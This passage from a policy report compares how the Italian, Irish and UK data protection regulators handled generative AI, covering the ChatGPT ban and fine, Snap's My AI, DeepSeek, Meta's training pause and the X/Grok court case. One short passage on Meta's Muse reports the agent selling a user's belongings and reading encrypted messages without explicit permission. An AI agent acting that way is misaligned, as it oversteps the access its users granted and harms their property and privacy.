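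The Garante lifted its ban on ChatGPT although OpenAI had done less than the regulator had asked on two points. The Garante had demanded an age gate that would keep out all minors, but OpenAI let in 13- to 17-year-olds who stated that a parent had agreed. It had also demanded a tool for correcting false personal data or, failing that, deleting it. OpenAI offered an email address and a form, and said it was still researching correction. The law did not specify how much compliance was enough to lift the ban.

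The conditions also did not require OpenAI to retrain its models or delete anything. The Garante barred OpenAI from relying on its contract with users as the legal ground for training on their data and told it to choose between consent and legitimate interests. OpenAI chose legitimate interests. It later told the Garante that more than 99% of its pre-training data came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. The order allowed this data collection to continue, but changed what people could find out about it and whether they could object.

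The last two conditions strained relations between OpenAI and the Garante. On 15 May OpenAI placed notices in two newspapers, *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa*, and *La Repubblica* carried an interview with its chief technology officer, Mira Murati. The Garante objected strongly because OpenAI had not agreed the content with it beforehand, as required. OpenAI then proposed messages on television and radio, but in June the Garante judged these too modest to reach the public. The Garante was less strict about age verification. OpenAI sent it five options, including Italy's public digital identity system, and the Garante left the choice to the company.

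### What Dublin and London did in the same months

The DPC had received OpenAI's breach report a week before the Italian ban. It sent the company questions about the incident on 13 April, and OpenAI answered on 27 April, the day before ChatGPT returned to Italy. Helen Dixon, then Ireland's commissioner, said publicly that month that regulators should work out how to regulate chatbots properly before rushing into bans that would not stand up. The DPC could have restricted ChatGPT in Ireland on the same legal basis the Garante used in Italy, but chose not to.

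The DPC had more influence over Google, for which it was the lead authority. In June 2023 Google postponed the EU launch of its chatbot, Bard, after the DPC said it had not yet seen an impact assessment. Google launched Bard a month later with more information and controls for users. The DPC obtained this delay without a formal order, and it lasted about as long as ChatGPT's absence from Italy. Unlike the Italian ban, the delay covered the whole EU and came before anyone there had used the product.

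The ICO responded to the arrival of chatbots with a blog post on 3 April 2023 that listed eight questions for developers and users of generative AI. The questions covered much the same subjects as the Italian order, including the legal ground, transparency and the impact assessment, but no company had to answer them. The ICO's first formal case followed soon afterwards and concerned Snap, the American company behind the messaging app Snapchat.

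Snap's chatbot, My AI, runs on OpenAI's technology. Snap gave it to paying subscribers on 27 February 2023 and to all UK users on 19 April. The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) sets out how the regulator moved from requests to threats:

1. On 20 April, the day after the full launch, the ICO met Snap at the company's request and asked it to answer the eight questions.
2. In May it asked for the impact assessment. Snap declined, calling it a "live document", and the ICO issued a formal information notice on 19 May.
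3. Snap handed over redacted versions, then complete ones on 5 June after the ICO insisted. The ICO opened an investigation on 23 June.
4. On 6 October it issued a preliminary enforcement notice. If the ICO had confirmed it, Snap would have had to stop processing UK users' data for My AI until it produced an adequate assessment.
5. Snap sent in a new assessment, its fifth, on 22 November. On 21 May 2024 the ICO found that this version complied, so it had no grounds for an order.

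Children were a large part of the ICO's concern. Before the general release, about 35.5% of My AI's average daily users were aged 13 to 17. The commissioner called Snap's first assessments a "worrying failure" in the ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023). The first four versions of the assessment recorded a high remaining risk to this age group, which would have obliged Snap to consult the ICO before processing the data. Snap said in a signed witness statement that the entry was a mistake, and the ICO accepted this.

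This is close to the tit-for-tat sequence that Ayres and Braithwaite recommend. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Insights from the ICO’s Snap decision on GenAI enforcement* took the outcome as a sign that the ICO was keeping its promise to be a pro-innovation regulator, at least for now. The ICO (2024) used the closure to warn the industry to deal with data protection risks before bringing products to market.

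Snap and OpenAI took similar amounts of time to give way once a regulator threatened to stop their products. Snap produced its new assessment 47 days after the preliminary notice, and OpenAI met the Garante's first conditions 29 days after the ban. The cases differed mostly in the months before the threat, when the ICO was still asking for documents and Snap's chatbot was running. In its notice, the ICO demanded a better assessment, whereas most of the Garante's conditions concerned things the public could see or use. The ICO made no finding on whether the rest of My AI's processing was lawful.

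### The ChatGPT taskforce

On 13 April 2023, two days after the Garante set its conditions, the EDPB created a taskforce on ChatGPT. The EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024) explains that the taskforce was needed because OpenAI had no lead authority in the EU and several EU authorities had opened investigations. The taskforce reported on 23 May 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT returned to Italy.

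The taskforce's report is the EDPB's first official document on how the GDPR applies to AI, and it offers only "preliminary views", according to William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*. The taskforce was firmest on accuracy. It said that OpenAI processed data to train a model, not necessarily to supply accurate information, but that users were likely to take the answers as fact, so OpenAI had to tell them how unreliable the output could be. It added that such warnings help but are "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle" (Silicon Republic, *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB*, 2024).

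The report contained no orders to OpenAI, and by the time it came out the company had a lead authority, the DPC, which had recognised its Irish establishment on 15 February 2024. Other authorities that had opened cases then passed their files to the DPC, as the Tribunale di Roma (2026) noted.

### How much the order caused

The best evidence of the order's effect is that OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and nowhere else in the EU, and that only Italian users had to prove their age to Yoti. The GDPR applied across the EU, so its wording cannot explain the difference. OpenAI argued that neither Italian law nor the GDPR required age verification and that it was complying voluntarily.

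The objection form for people who do not use ChatGPT is nearly as clear an example of the Garante's influence. OpenAI told the Garante at a hearing in April 2024 that it had no such mechanism at first and adopted one after the Garante intervened.

The evidence that the order caused the other changes is weaker, because OpenAI had begun some of them before it. OpenAI and its lawyers started documenting their legal ground on 11 January 2023 and finished a first draft on 24 February. The company put its opt-out form for users online in February and added a reference to legitimate interests to its privacy policy on 14 March. On 25 April, three days before ChatGPT returned to Italy, OpenAI let users everywhere keep new chats out of training by switching off their chat history. Murati told Reuters that the Italian ban had not prompted this change. The timing suggests that the ban may have hastened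 it, but settling the question would require OpenAI's planning records.

OpenAI's statements to the Garante also need careful reading because it made them while facing a fine. Under Article 83, both its earlier diligence and its cooperation could reduce the amount, so it had reason to say that its privacy work was well under way before March and that the Garante had improved it. The Garante had reason to stress what happened after it stepped in.

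Canada's privacy commissioner also opened an investigation into ChatGPT on 4 April, and Spain's authority did so on 13 April, the day the DPC sent its questions and the EDPB set up its taskforce. OpenAI, which had fewer than 400 employees at the start of 2023, said it had received requests from many authorities in a very short time. Most of the known European activity came after 11 April, so it cannot explain the content of the Italian conditions. It may well explain why OpenAI offered the objection form to all Europeans, since that would answer several authorities at once.

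Comparing ChatGPT in Italy and Ireland can't isolate the effect of the Italian order, because by May 2023 its notices and forms were much the same in both countries, and Irish users had probably benefited from the order too. There is also no similar product, launched at the same time by a similar company and left alone by every regulator, to show how much OpenAI would have changed on its own.

A single case therefore supports only a limited conclusion. The order caused the withdrawal and the Italian age checks, and very probably the objection form for non-users. It also set the timetable for the other changes, but it is much less certain that OpenAI would have gone another year without better notices and opt-outs if the Garante had done nothing.

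### Decision 755

The Garante kept investigating after ChatGPT returned to Italy. It sent OpenAI its formal charges in January 2024, adopted Decision 755 on 2 November and announced it on 20 December. It fined OpenAI €15 million, the first GDPR fine for generative AI according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024).

| GDPR articles | What the Garante decided | Result |
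|---|---|---|
| 5(2) and 6 | OpenAI could not show that it had chosen a legal ground for training before it launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 | €9 million, jointly with the next two rows |
| 5(1)(a), 12 and 13 | The privacy policy was in English only, hard to reach before sign-up, and silent on training | Part of the €9 million |
| 24 and 25(1) | OpenAI did not check age or parental permission, although its own terms required permission for under-18s | Part of the €9 million |
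| 33 | OpenAI did not report the March 2023 breach to the Garante | €320,000 |
| 83(5)(e) | OpenAI disobeyed the order on the information campaign | €5.68 million |
| 8 | The rules on children's consent did not apply, because OpenAI relied on a contract with its users | No infringement |
| 5(1)(d) | Inaccurate statements about people were a continuing problem | No finding; file to the DPC |

The Garante found that OpenAI had no proof of having chosen a legal ground in time. The first draft of the impact assessment came almost three months after the launch, and the separate assessment of legitimate interests was undated. The Garante left the DPC to decide whether legitimate interests can justify training a model on scraped data.

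The Garante divided the case this way because OpenAI had acquired an Irish establishment during the inquiry. It reasoned that it could still punish infringements that were complete before 15 February 2024, such as launching without a documented legal ground, but that continuing ones, such as false output, now belonged to the lead authority. The Tribunale di Roma rejected this division in March 2026 and annulled the whole decision, holding that the case should have gone to Ireland.

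The Garante fined OpenAI €9 million for the three linked infringements. The maximum for the most serious infringements was about €38 million, based on OpenAI's worldwide turnover of about €948 million in 2023, so the fine was just under a quarter of the maximum. The Garante treated the infringements as serious partly because of the number of people affected. ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy in March 2023, and the training data could include information about anyone in the country who appeared on the web. The Garante gave OpenAI no credit for the short duration of the infringements, because they had ended only as a result of the Garante's ban. It did give credit for the notices and age gates that followed.

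More than a third of OpenAI's total fine was for the disputed information campaign. The fine for a few weeks of poorly coordinated publicity was over 17 times the fine for failing to report a data breach, mainly because the Garante had made the campaign a condition of ChatGPT's return. An authority that lets a company return in exchange for promises has to punish broken promises heavily if it wants the next company to take its conditions seriously. OpenAI called the matter a misunderstanding and pointed out that it had no marketing department at the time.

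The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign under Article 166(7) of the Italian Privacy Code. It was to run on radio and television, in newspapers and online, and to tell people how to object to training and have their data deleted. OpenAI could have settled the fine by paying half within 60 days, but it appealed, which automatically suspended the campaign. After the judgment, the Garante temporarily removed the text of Decision 755 from its website.

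In the ChatGPT case, the Garante obtained the changes of April 2023 through a provisional order and the negotiation that followed. The fine came a year and a half later, so it cannot have caused the changes, though OpenAI may have feared a fine all along. The Garante spent those 18 months preparing a final decision, which was overturned on its first appeal.

### Replika and DeepSeek

The Garante had already used the same method on a smaller company. In February 2023, two months before the ChatGPT ban, it ordered Luka, the San Francisco company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. Replika is an app in which people talk to an artificial friend or partner, and the Garante was worried about children and emotionally fragile adults. It fined Luka €5 million in April 2025 and announced the fine in May. Much as it had with OpenAI, it found that Luka had not identified a legal ground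 for its processing, had an inadequate privacy policy, and did not check users' ages, although Luka said minors could not use the app.

Two years after the order, the Garante still found defects in the age check that Luka had since introduced. It also opened a separate inquiry into the training of the model behind Replika. An urgent order can therefore get a company to engage with the regulator without securing full compliance, even on a problem as specific as an age check.

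DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the chatbot of the same name, responded to the Garante quite differently from OpenAI. Its chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025. The Garante asked the two Chinese companies that provide it what data they collected, why, on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante considered this answer wholly insufficient, and on 30 January it imposed an immediate limitation on their processing of Italian users' data and opened an investigation. Chiara (2025) cites the block in an article on Decision 755.

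OpenAI had also disputed the GDPR's reach, telling the Garante that the regulation had begun to apply only once people in the EU discovered ChatGPT and started using it as a service. The Garante answered that a free, simple online service available worldwide was on offer in the EU from its first day. That reasoning applies equally to DeepSeek. Unlike DeepSeek, OpenAI complied before it argued. It had investors, paying customers and a new subsidiary in Europe, so it had much more to lose there than DeepSeek did.

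The DeepSeek app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores shortly before the order, but people who already had it could keep using it, and the website was still accessible. The Garante could forbid the processing but had no practical way to stop it on servers in China.

In both cases, the Italian authority used its power under Article 58(2)(f) against a company with no EU establishment, but only OpenAI negotiated. This suggests that an order works through what the company stands to lose rather than by its own legal force. The comparison is imperfect because the cases are almost two years apart and relations between Europe and China affect any Chinese company's dealings with a European regulator.

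DeepSeek did cooperate with Italy's competition regulator, which had objected that the chatbot did not warn users clearly enough about false answers. The regulator closed its case around the start of 2026 after the company promised better warnings. That demand was easier to meet than the Garante's, which covered the company's whole handling of data. The Garante's order had no end date, and the Garante does not appear to have lifted it.

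## Meta's AI training under the EU and UK regulators

Meta's plan to train AI models on Facebook and Instagram posts is a better basis for judging how much a regulator's choices add to the text of the law than the Italian cases of OpenAI and DeepSeek, which had very little in common. Meta put one plan to two regulators at about the same time, under almost identical articles. The DPC handled it for the EU and the ICO for the UK. Meta paused the plan in both places on 14 June 2024. Three months later it announced that it would resume in the UK, and seven months after that it announced the same for the EU.

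### One plan for the whole of Europe

In March 2024 Meta told the Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it intended to train its large language model on content that adults had made public on Facebook and Instagram (*DPC statement on Meta AI*, 2025). In *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way*, Fratta (2024) told users on Meta's behalf that the company would use public posts, comments, photos and captions, but not private messages between friends and family or anything from the accounts of Europeans under 18. Meta chose legitimate interests as its legal ground, so Article 21 gave people a right to object.

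From 22 May, Meta sent people in Europe more than two billion notifications and emails with a link to an objection form. Anyone who submitted the form before training began would be left out of that round and all later ones. Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland, Hamburg DPAs take action on Meta's AI training model* reported that the deadline was 26 June. Fratta wrote that users could reach the form in three clicks and that it had fewer fields than the forms of other companies offering generative AI in the EU.

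noyb wanted Meta to ask for consent instead. On 6 June it complained to authorities in 11 countries and asked them to stop the plan under the urgency procedure in Article 66. France, Germany and Italy were among the 11, according to Mobile World Live. Eight days later Meta announced that it was pausing.

The three parties described the pause differently. In an update to Fratta's post, Meta said it was disappointed by the DPC's request "on behalf of the European DPAs", complaining that it had already incorporated regulators' feedback and that the European authorities had known of the plan since March. It added that the delay would also let it deal with specific requests from the ICO. The Data Protection Commission's *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024), published that day, only welcomed Meta's decision. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* later said that Meta had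 agreed to the DPC's request. The ICO's *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI* (2024) said that Meta had "responded to our request to pause and review" the plans, after the ICO passed on concerns from British users.

The Irish and UK regulators' requests may both have mattered, but Meta's account puts the Irish one first. Until then, the UK and the EU had been part of one European rollout, and Meta might have held back the British part for convenience even if the ICO had made no request. In that case, the pause for British users was partly due to the Irish regulator, much as Irish users had probably benefited from the Italian order against OpenAI.

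Meta gave way before either regulator used a corrective power, though the DPC could have gone to the High Court and the ICO could have issued an enforcement notice. The pause was a setback for Meta, which said that without local training data it could offer Europeans only a "second-rate experience" and so could not launch its Meta AI assistant there for the time being. A lead authority captured by the companies based in its country would be unlikely to request such a pause.

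However, the timing makes the DPC look less bold. It had known of the plan for almost three months, and Meta had already sent out its notices. The pause came only after complaints from noyb and calls for action from authorities in several countries, which CAIDP's *Meta Pauses Launch of AI Models in Europe Amid Privacy Concerns* also credits. If the DPC had done nothing, one of those authorities could have used Article 66 to act without it.

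### Two dates of return

On 13 September 2024, 91 days after the pause, Meta's *Building AI Technology for the UK in a Responsible and Transparent Way* (2024) announced that the company would begin training on British users' public content "over the coming months" and start notifying users the following week. Meta announced its EU plans in mid-April 2025. By 22 April, Iceland was urging people to object quickly, according to Ísland.is' *Meta starts training its artificial intelligence using Europeans’ personal data* (2025). Iceland also falls under the DPC's lead because the GDPR covers the wider European Economic Area (EEA). Meta began training on EU users' data on 27 May 2025, 347 days after the pause.

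Comparing the UK's 91 days directly with the EU's 347 would exaggerate the difference, because the UK figure counts the days to an announcement and the EU figure to the start of training.

| | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 14 June 2024 | 14 June 2024 |
| Meta announces its return | 13 September 2024, after 91 days | Mid-April 2025, after about ten months |
| Training begins | Exact date not public | 27 May 2025, after 347 days |

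The UK and EU announcements came about seven months apart. The gap between the start dates is harder to measure because the ICO (2024) expected processing to begin "in the coming weeks", while Meta spoke of months. Even if Meta had waited until the last day of 2024 to start in the UK, it would have done so almost five months before it started in the EU.

The ICO used the three months to ask for changes to the objection process, then left the decision to Meta and said it would monitor what happened. Meta thanked the ICO for "clarity and certainty" and for guidance that supported its reliance on legitimate interests. The ICO said on the same day that it had not given regulatory approval and that Meta had to ensure and demonstrate its own compliance. This gave Meta enough reassurance to go ahead and left the ICO free to act later.

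The EU route had four stages:

1. **June to September 2024.** Meta kept its plan on hold while the DPC continued to discuss it with the company and with other authorities. In September the DPC asked the EDPB for a formal opinion on AI models.
2. **September to December 2024.** The EDPB prepared the opinion and adopted it on 17 December.
3. **December 2024 to February 2025.** Meta reassessed its plan in light of the opinion and sent the DPC updated documents.
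4. **February to May 2025.** The DPC reviewed the documents, collected feedback from the other authorities and made recommendations. Meta announced its return, notified users again and began training.

The EDPB's part took about three and a half months, less than a third of the 347 days. Without it, the EU process would still have been much longer than the British one. The first stage alone took nearly as long as the ICO's whole process, and it ended with a question to the EDPB, not with Meta resuming training.

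### Opinion 28/2024

The DPC did not have to ask the EDPB for an opinion. It said it wanted harmonisation across Europe and clarity on several questions about training and deploying AI models. An opinion would also protect the DPC as lead authority, because other authorities would find it harder to challenge an Irish outcome that followed the EDPB's criteria. Under Article 65, if an authority does not follow an opinion, other authorities can take the matter to the EDPB for a binding decision.

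In Opinion 28/2024 the EDPB did not rule on Meta's plan or any other company's. It accepted that a developer can rely on legitimate interests to train a model, and it explained how authorities should apply each part of the test:

- **The interest** must be lawful, clearly stated, and real rather than speculative. The EDPB gave the example of building a conversational agent to assist users.
- **Necessity** depends partly on how much personal data the developer uses.
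- **Balancing** depends heavily on what people could reasonably expect. Authorities should consider whether the data was public, where the developer obtained it, what relationship the person has with the developer, and whether people even know that their data is online.

A developer that would otherwise fail the balancing test can adopt measures to reduce the effect on people. The EDPB suggested waiting a reasonable time between collecting data and training on it, and letting people opt out from the start without giving a reason. Meta was not required to adopt these measures, but it had a strong reason to, because they could help it pass the test.

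The EDPB also considered what happens after a company trains a model unlawfully. If the model still contains personal data and the same company uses it, an authority must judge case by case whether the missing legal ground makes that use unlawful too. If another company deploys the model, that company should make an appropriate check on whether the developer trained it lawfully. If the model is anonymous, meaning the chance of anyone extracting personal data from it is insignificant, the GDPR no longer applies to its operation, and the earlier infringement does not affect it.

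According to the EDPB, authorities can still punish the unlawful training itself by fining the developer, restricting its processing, or ordering it to erase the unlawfully used data. If these measures are not enough or not feasible, they can order the developer to delete the whole dataset or the model.

This mattered more to Meta than to a company that does not release its models. Fratta described the model as one "that we release openly", so other businesses could download it and build products on it. A finding of unlawful training could have created legal doubts for all of them, and Meta had no way to recall their copies. Waiting for the Opinion was an easy way to reduce that risk. Meta did not wait in the UK, where it announced that it would resume its training plans in the same month that the DPC asked for the Opinion.

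### Hamburg and the other authorities

The DPC reviewed Meta's new documents with feedback from the other authorities, but it is hard to tell from outside how much that feedback affected the result. Because no formal inquiry was open, the other authorities could only comment or use the urgency procedure in Article 66 of the GDPR.

Hamburg's data protection commissioner came closest to doing this. The commissioner had jurisdiction over Meta in Germany because Meta's German office is there, and had supported the pause in June 2024. On 21 May 2025 the DPC published its statement on Meta's safeguards. Soon afterwards Hamburg sent Meta a "hearing letter", which gives a company the chance to respond before a German authority takes a measure. ICLE's *Meta Is About to Start AI Training on Public EU User Data*, a commentary from an American think tank published the next day, described the letter as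 a possible sign that German officials would try to overrule Dublin, as they had in the past.

The Hamburg authority took no further action. On 23 May, a court in Cologne refused a German consumer group's request for an injunction, and Meta started training on the planned date. An order from Hamburg would have been temporary and limited to Germany, but the threat of one may still have affected the talks in Dublin, since a German ban would have embarrassed both the DPC and Meta.

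### What each regulator obtained

Both regulators began with a plan that already had notices and an objection form. The changes they announced were these:

| | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Notices | In-app notices to adult users | Updated notices, with notifications to all users in 2024 and again in 2025 |
| Objection form | Simpler, more prominent and easier to find | Simpler; works inside the apps and in every country |
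| Time to object | A longer window before training | A longer notice period; the form was available for over a year |
| Control over old posts | None announced | Information on how to switch all public posts to private |
| Treatment of the data | None announced | De-identification, filtering of the training data, and filters on the model's output |
| Meta's internal documents | None announced | Updated DPIA, legitimate interests assessment and compatibility assessment |
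| Follow-up | Monitoring by the ICO | Monitoring by the DPC, and a report from Meta on how well the safeguards work |
| Regulator's approval | None | None |

In a compatibility assessment, a company explains how a new use of data fits the purpose for which it first collected the data. People posted on Facebook to reach their friends or the public, and training a chatbot is a different purpose.

The EU list is longer, perhaps partly because the DPC published more than the ICO. The DPC described Meta's measures in detail, while the ICO's statement on the resumption is two paragraphs long. Meta may have updated its British documents too. One of the Irish items is also partly a result of the delay, because Meta opened the objection form in May 2024 and did not start training for another year.

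De-identification and filtering, which affect the data itself, matter most for people who never saw a notice or did not understand it, because they need not do anything to be protected. The DPC announced these measures and the ICO did not, which is the clearest substantive difference between the two outcomes.

However, Meta obtained the same basic design from both regulators. It trains on adults' public content on the ground of legitimate interests, and people who want to stay out have to object. Meta proposed this design in May 2024. Neither regulator insisted on consent, which may be because Articles 6 and 21 have the same wording in the EU and UK GDPR, but may also be because both regulators were negotiating over Meta's design.

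The report that Meta must give the DPC is the only public commitment to test whether the safeguards work. In May 2025 the DPC expected it that October, but in its annual report for 2025 the DPC said it was due once Meta had completed a training run with EU data. The deadline now depends on an event that Meta controls. The DPC has obtained a similar report from Meta on another product. In March 2025 Meta introduced an optional facial recognition tool in the EU to detect scam advertisements that misuse celebrities' faces. By August it had delivered the evaluation that the DPC required, which the DPC later shared with other European authorities. The training report is more important because it concerns far more people and because the DPC needs it to judge whether its own recommendations were sufficient.

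### The campaigners' objections

noyb and Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, objected to the opt-out itself. In their view Meta needed consent, so a better objection form could not make the plan lawful. Open Rights Group complained to the ICO in July 2024 on behalf of five Meta users. It asked for a full investigation under Article 58(1) and a binding decision under Article 58(2) to protect them and more than 50 million other people in the UK.

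When Meta resumed its AI training plan, Open Rights Group said in *ICO fails UK Meta users* that the ICO had ignored the complaint. It also argued that Meta had widened the plan to include comments, although Fratta's post in June had already listed public comments. Its stronger point was that Meta had not explained how people who did not object in time could have their data deleted once a model had learned from it, even though UK law gives them a right to erasure.

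The ICO's head of public affairs replied on 25 September, 72 days after the date of the complaint letter (O'Callaghan, 2024). O'Callaghan wrote that the ICO had taken note of the complaint to inform its work, that Meta had made changes, and that the ICO was confident in its approach. O'Callaghan did not give a view on whether Meta needed consent or answer the question of deletion, and offered a meeting but no investigation.

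noyb received a partial answer from the EU process. The EDPB's acceptance that developers can rely on legitimate interests undercut the argument that only consent would do, but it left room to argue that Meta's balancing failed. In its statement of May 2025 the DPC listed Meta's new measures and did not explain how it thought the balance came out. ICLE inferred that the DPC did not object to Meta's choice of legal ground. The DPC has since repeated that it has neither approved Meta's training nor found it compliant. noyb sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter that month and threatened a collective action.

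Both regulators relied on recommendations, which got changes faster than an inquiry would have, but neither publicly settled the main legal question about Meta's plan. A formal decision would have given the campaigners reasoning to challenge and Meta a ruling to appeal. Davis's worry about unreviewed leniency applies equally to both authorities, so it does not explain why one route took longer.

### A second comparison: Muse

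Meta has since launched another product, Muse, under both regulators. Muse is a personal AI agent that carries out tasks such as booking a trip or buying presents. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as working across the apps a person uses every day, from its own secure computer with a browser. Muse may therefore need access to a person's email, accounts and purchases, including information about people who have never used it.

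Meta announced Muse in the US on 8 September 2026 (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026) and launched it in the UK on 24 November. The EU launch followed on 7 December (Meta, *Meet Muse*, 2026), 13 days after the UK launch, compared with a gap of about seven months between the training announcements.

The ICO said in its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) that it had made Meta's responsibilities clear before the launch, particularly the duty to let users and the wider public understand and control how Muse uses their data. Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, which the ICO chose although it could by then have demanded technical reports. *Meta expands Muse to the U.K* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, worked with Meta on its terms and conditions. *Meta’s Muse launch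 in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight* (The News International, 2026) reported that the Financial Conduct Authority warned technology firms on the day of the launch that their agents might be providing regulated financial services.

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced no equivalent scheme for Muse. However, three days before the EU launch, its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) said that several firms had dropped plans to train on private messages. The statement named no company. EU users of Muse have a separate setting that controls whether Meta can use their conversations to improve its models, according to GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls for access* (2026).

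Such settings protect only people who understand them. *Meta launches Muse in the EU* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a user who unwittingly gave Muse permission to sell belongings on Facebook Marketplace. The agent sold them and arranged a collection from the user's home. Hutchinson also cites a Reuters report that Muse agents had read encrypted messages in other apps without explicit permission. Reuters published the report on 18 November, and Meta launched Muse in both markets within the next three weeks.

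Regulators have more reason to delay Meta's training plan than Muse, because the plan put people's old posts to a new use they had never asked for, while adults have to sign up for Muse. Muse is still useful as a check, because it involved the same company and the same two authorities, with the same difference in their legal positions.

### Why the EU took longer

Meta had to satisfy one data protection authority in the UK and, in principle, those of 30 countries in the EEA. This clearly caused delays in 2024 and 2025, when the DPC consulted the EDPB and then gathered feedback from its counterparts. But the EEA had the same 30 countries when Meta launched Muse, and the EU was only 13 days behind. The number of authorities seems to matter most when they are likely to disagree on an unsettled point of law. In June 2024 they had no common position on training with users' posts, but by 2026 they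 had Opinion 28/2024 and experience of applying it.

Meta resumed its AI training plans in the UK before the EU, and market size does not explain that order. The EU has about 450 million people and the UK about 69 million, so Meta lost more from each month of delay in the EU. The size of the EU market may help to explain why Meta accepted more conditions there, but the UK obtained the main changes to the objection form without the leverage of a large market.

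Brexit made different outcomes possible. If the UK had still been in the one-stop-shop, the DPC would have led for British users too, and Meta would probably have returned to both markets in May 2025. Because the UK had left, the ICO could decide alone, but it did not have to decide quickly. It could have asked Meta to wait a few months for the EDPB's view on a nearly identical article. The DPC also had a choice, since it could have settled matters with Meta in September 2024 and risked an objection from Hamburg or another authority. The seven-month gap therefore came from a procedure that existed only in the EU, the DPC's decision to use it and the ICO's decision not to wait for it.

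A company may also launch in easier places first. Meta released Muse in the US, Canada, Japan, Singapore and Australia before the UK, and in the EU last. If Meta plans its launches in this order, part of any gap between the UK and the EU is a business decision that it would have made under any regulator. This explanation fits Muse better than it fits the training plan, which Meta originally scheduled for the UK and the EU together.

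The order of events could also have affected the safeguards. The simpler form and the longer time to object appeared in the UK before the EU, so Meta may have offered the DPC the same concessions it had made in the UK, which would have been easy to repeat. But the DPC had raised its own concerns before the pause, and the ICO's requests date from the same weeks, so either change could have been either regulator's idea.

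## X, LinkedIn and OpenAI under the Irish regulator

This section compares how one regulator treated three companies, after the earlier case in which Meta put the same plan to two regulators. X, LinkedIn and OpenAI all have their main EU establishment in Ireland, so the DPC is their lead authority and has the same powers over each. Between 2024 and 2026 it took X to court and opened two formal inquiries into the company. It handled LinkedIn's training plan and a new OpenAI product entirely through supervisory engagement. The wording of the law cannot explain this difference, because the DPC was applying the same law each time.

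### X and the posts behind Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and it runs on his social network X, formerly Twitter. On 7 May 2024, X began using the public posts of its users in the EU and the wider EEA to train Grok. At first, users who objected could make their accounts private or write to the company. X added a dedicated opt-out on 16 July, according to CPO Magazine, but a technical mistake delayed it for some users. The setting allowed training unless a user switched it off. SiliconANGLE's *X's new AI training opt-out setting draws regulatory scrutiny* (2024) reported that when users noticed the setting on 26 July, they could switch it off only in the web version.

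The DPC had been in talks with X about the training for months and had last been in touch the day before, but X did not wait for the talks to finish. A DPC spokesman said the regulator was "surprised", according to The Independent's *Irish watchdog ‘surprised’ over X move on user data*. The DPC asked X to stop and to postpone the next version of Grok, which it believed X had trained on Europeans' data. X refused both requests, according to the DPC's case as reported in The Irish Times' *Irish watchdog takes court action against Twitter over AI user data concerns* (2024). Meta had agreed to pause after a similar request two months earlier.

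The DPC then applied to the High Court for an urgent order under section 134 of the Data Protection Act 2018. It had never used this power, and no other lead authority had taken such a step, according to the Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024). The order would have covered the use of X users' personal data to develop, train or refine any AI system.

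X called the order "draconian" and said it could make it impossible to run the platform in Europe, according to The Journal's *X gives undertaking to High Court to temporarily cease processing data*. Pinsent Masons' *Irish proceedings remind firms of data protection obligations when developing AI* (2024), a law firm's account of the case, reports that X also complained that it had received the papers only two days before the 8 August hearing and needed time to gather technical evidence and perhaps hire an expert. The DPC replied that the processing was not complicated, however intricate the AI might be, and that X could later return with an accurate description and ask the court to lift the order.

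The two sides also disagreed about how much data X had processed. X said it had trained Grok on less than 0.001% of European users' public posts. The DPC answered that processing means much more than storing data. On that view, a company that filters a billion posts to pick out ten thousand has processed all billion. Although the DPC had asked for an order, it accepted that X's opt-out measures since July were adequate, and its objection on the opt-out concerned only the period before then.

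Ms Justice Reynolds was reluctant to give X more time while it was still using the data. According to The Journal, she would adjourn only if X gave an undertaking, a formal promise to the court. X promised that from 10.30 the next morning it would stop processing the posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August. On 4 September it made the promise permanent and said it had already deleted the data, and the DPC agreed to end the case.

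X gave its undertaking 13 days after the DPC publicly expressed surprise. The Irish system can therefore move quickly, even though the DPC, unlike the Garante, has to persuade a judge. But X had been processing the posts for 93 days by then, and the DPC was responsible for some of that delay. The DPC had reviewed a Grok model in May, according to Pinsent Masons, but its lawyers told the court that the matter became urgent only when X confirmed in correspondence when processing had begun.

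### What the undertaking left open

The undertaking covered 87 days of posts and did not stop X from training on posts published after 1 August, with the opt-out in place. The Journal's *Dispute between X and data watchdog over using personal data* (2024) describes a promise to delete the data and not to process it, with no duty to retrain or withdraw a model. Yet the judge had understood from X's letter that the company was using the data to train an early version of Grok, so if that training worked, X kept most of the benefit.

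This compares awkwardly with the case of Meta, which told the DPC about its plan in advance, paused when asked, and then waited 347 days to start. X started before arguing its case. It lost a dataset and had to pay lawyers, but it paid no fine. In Becker's terms, X may have lost less by going ahead than it would have by waiting, at least until the DPC opens a formal inquiry that can end in a penalty.

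noyb, which had complained about X to nine authorities, argued that the DPC had not pursued the core violations, according to Decision Marketing's *Musk bows to pressure to ditch ‘illegal’ AI training plan*. It was right that nobody had ruled on whether X had a legal ground for training on its users' posts. The judge had only been satisfied that the application was urgent. The Data Protection Commission (2024) announced on the day the case ended that it was asking the EDPB for the opinion on AI models that also held up Meta's return, and said the answer would help it deal with complaints about several companies.

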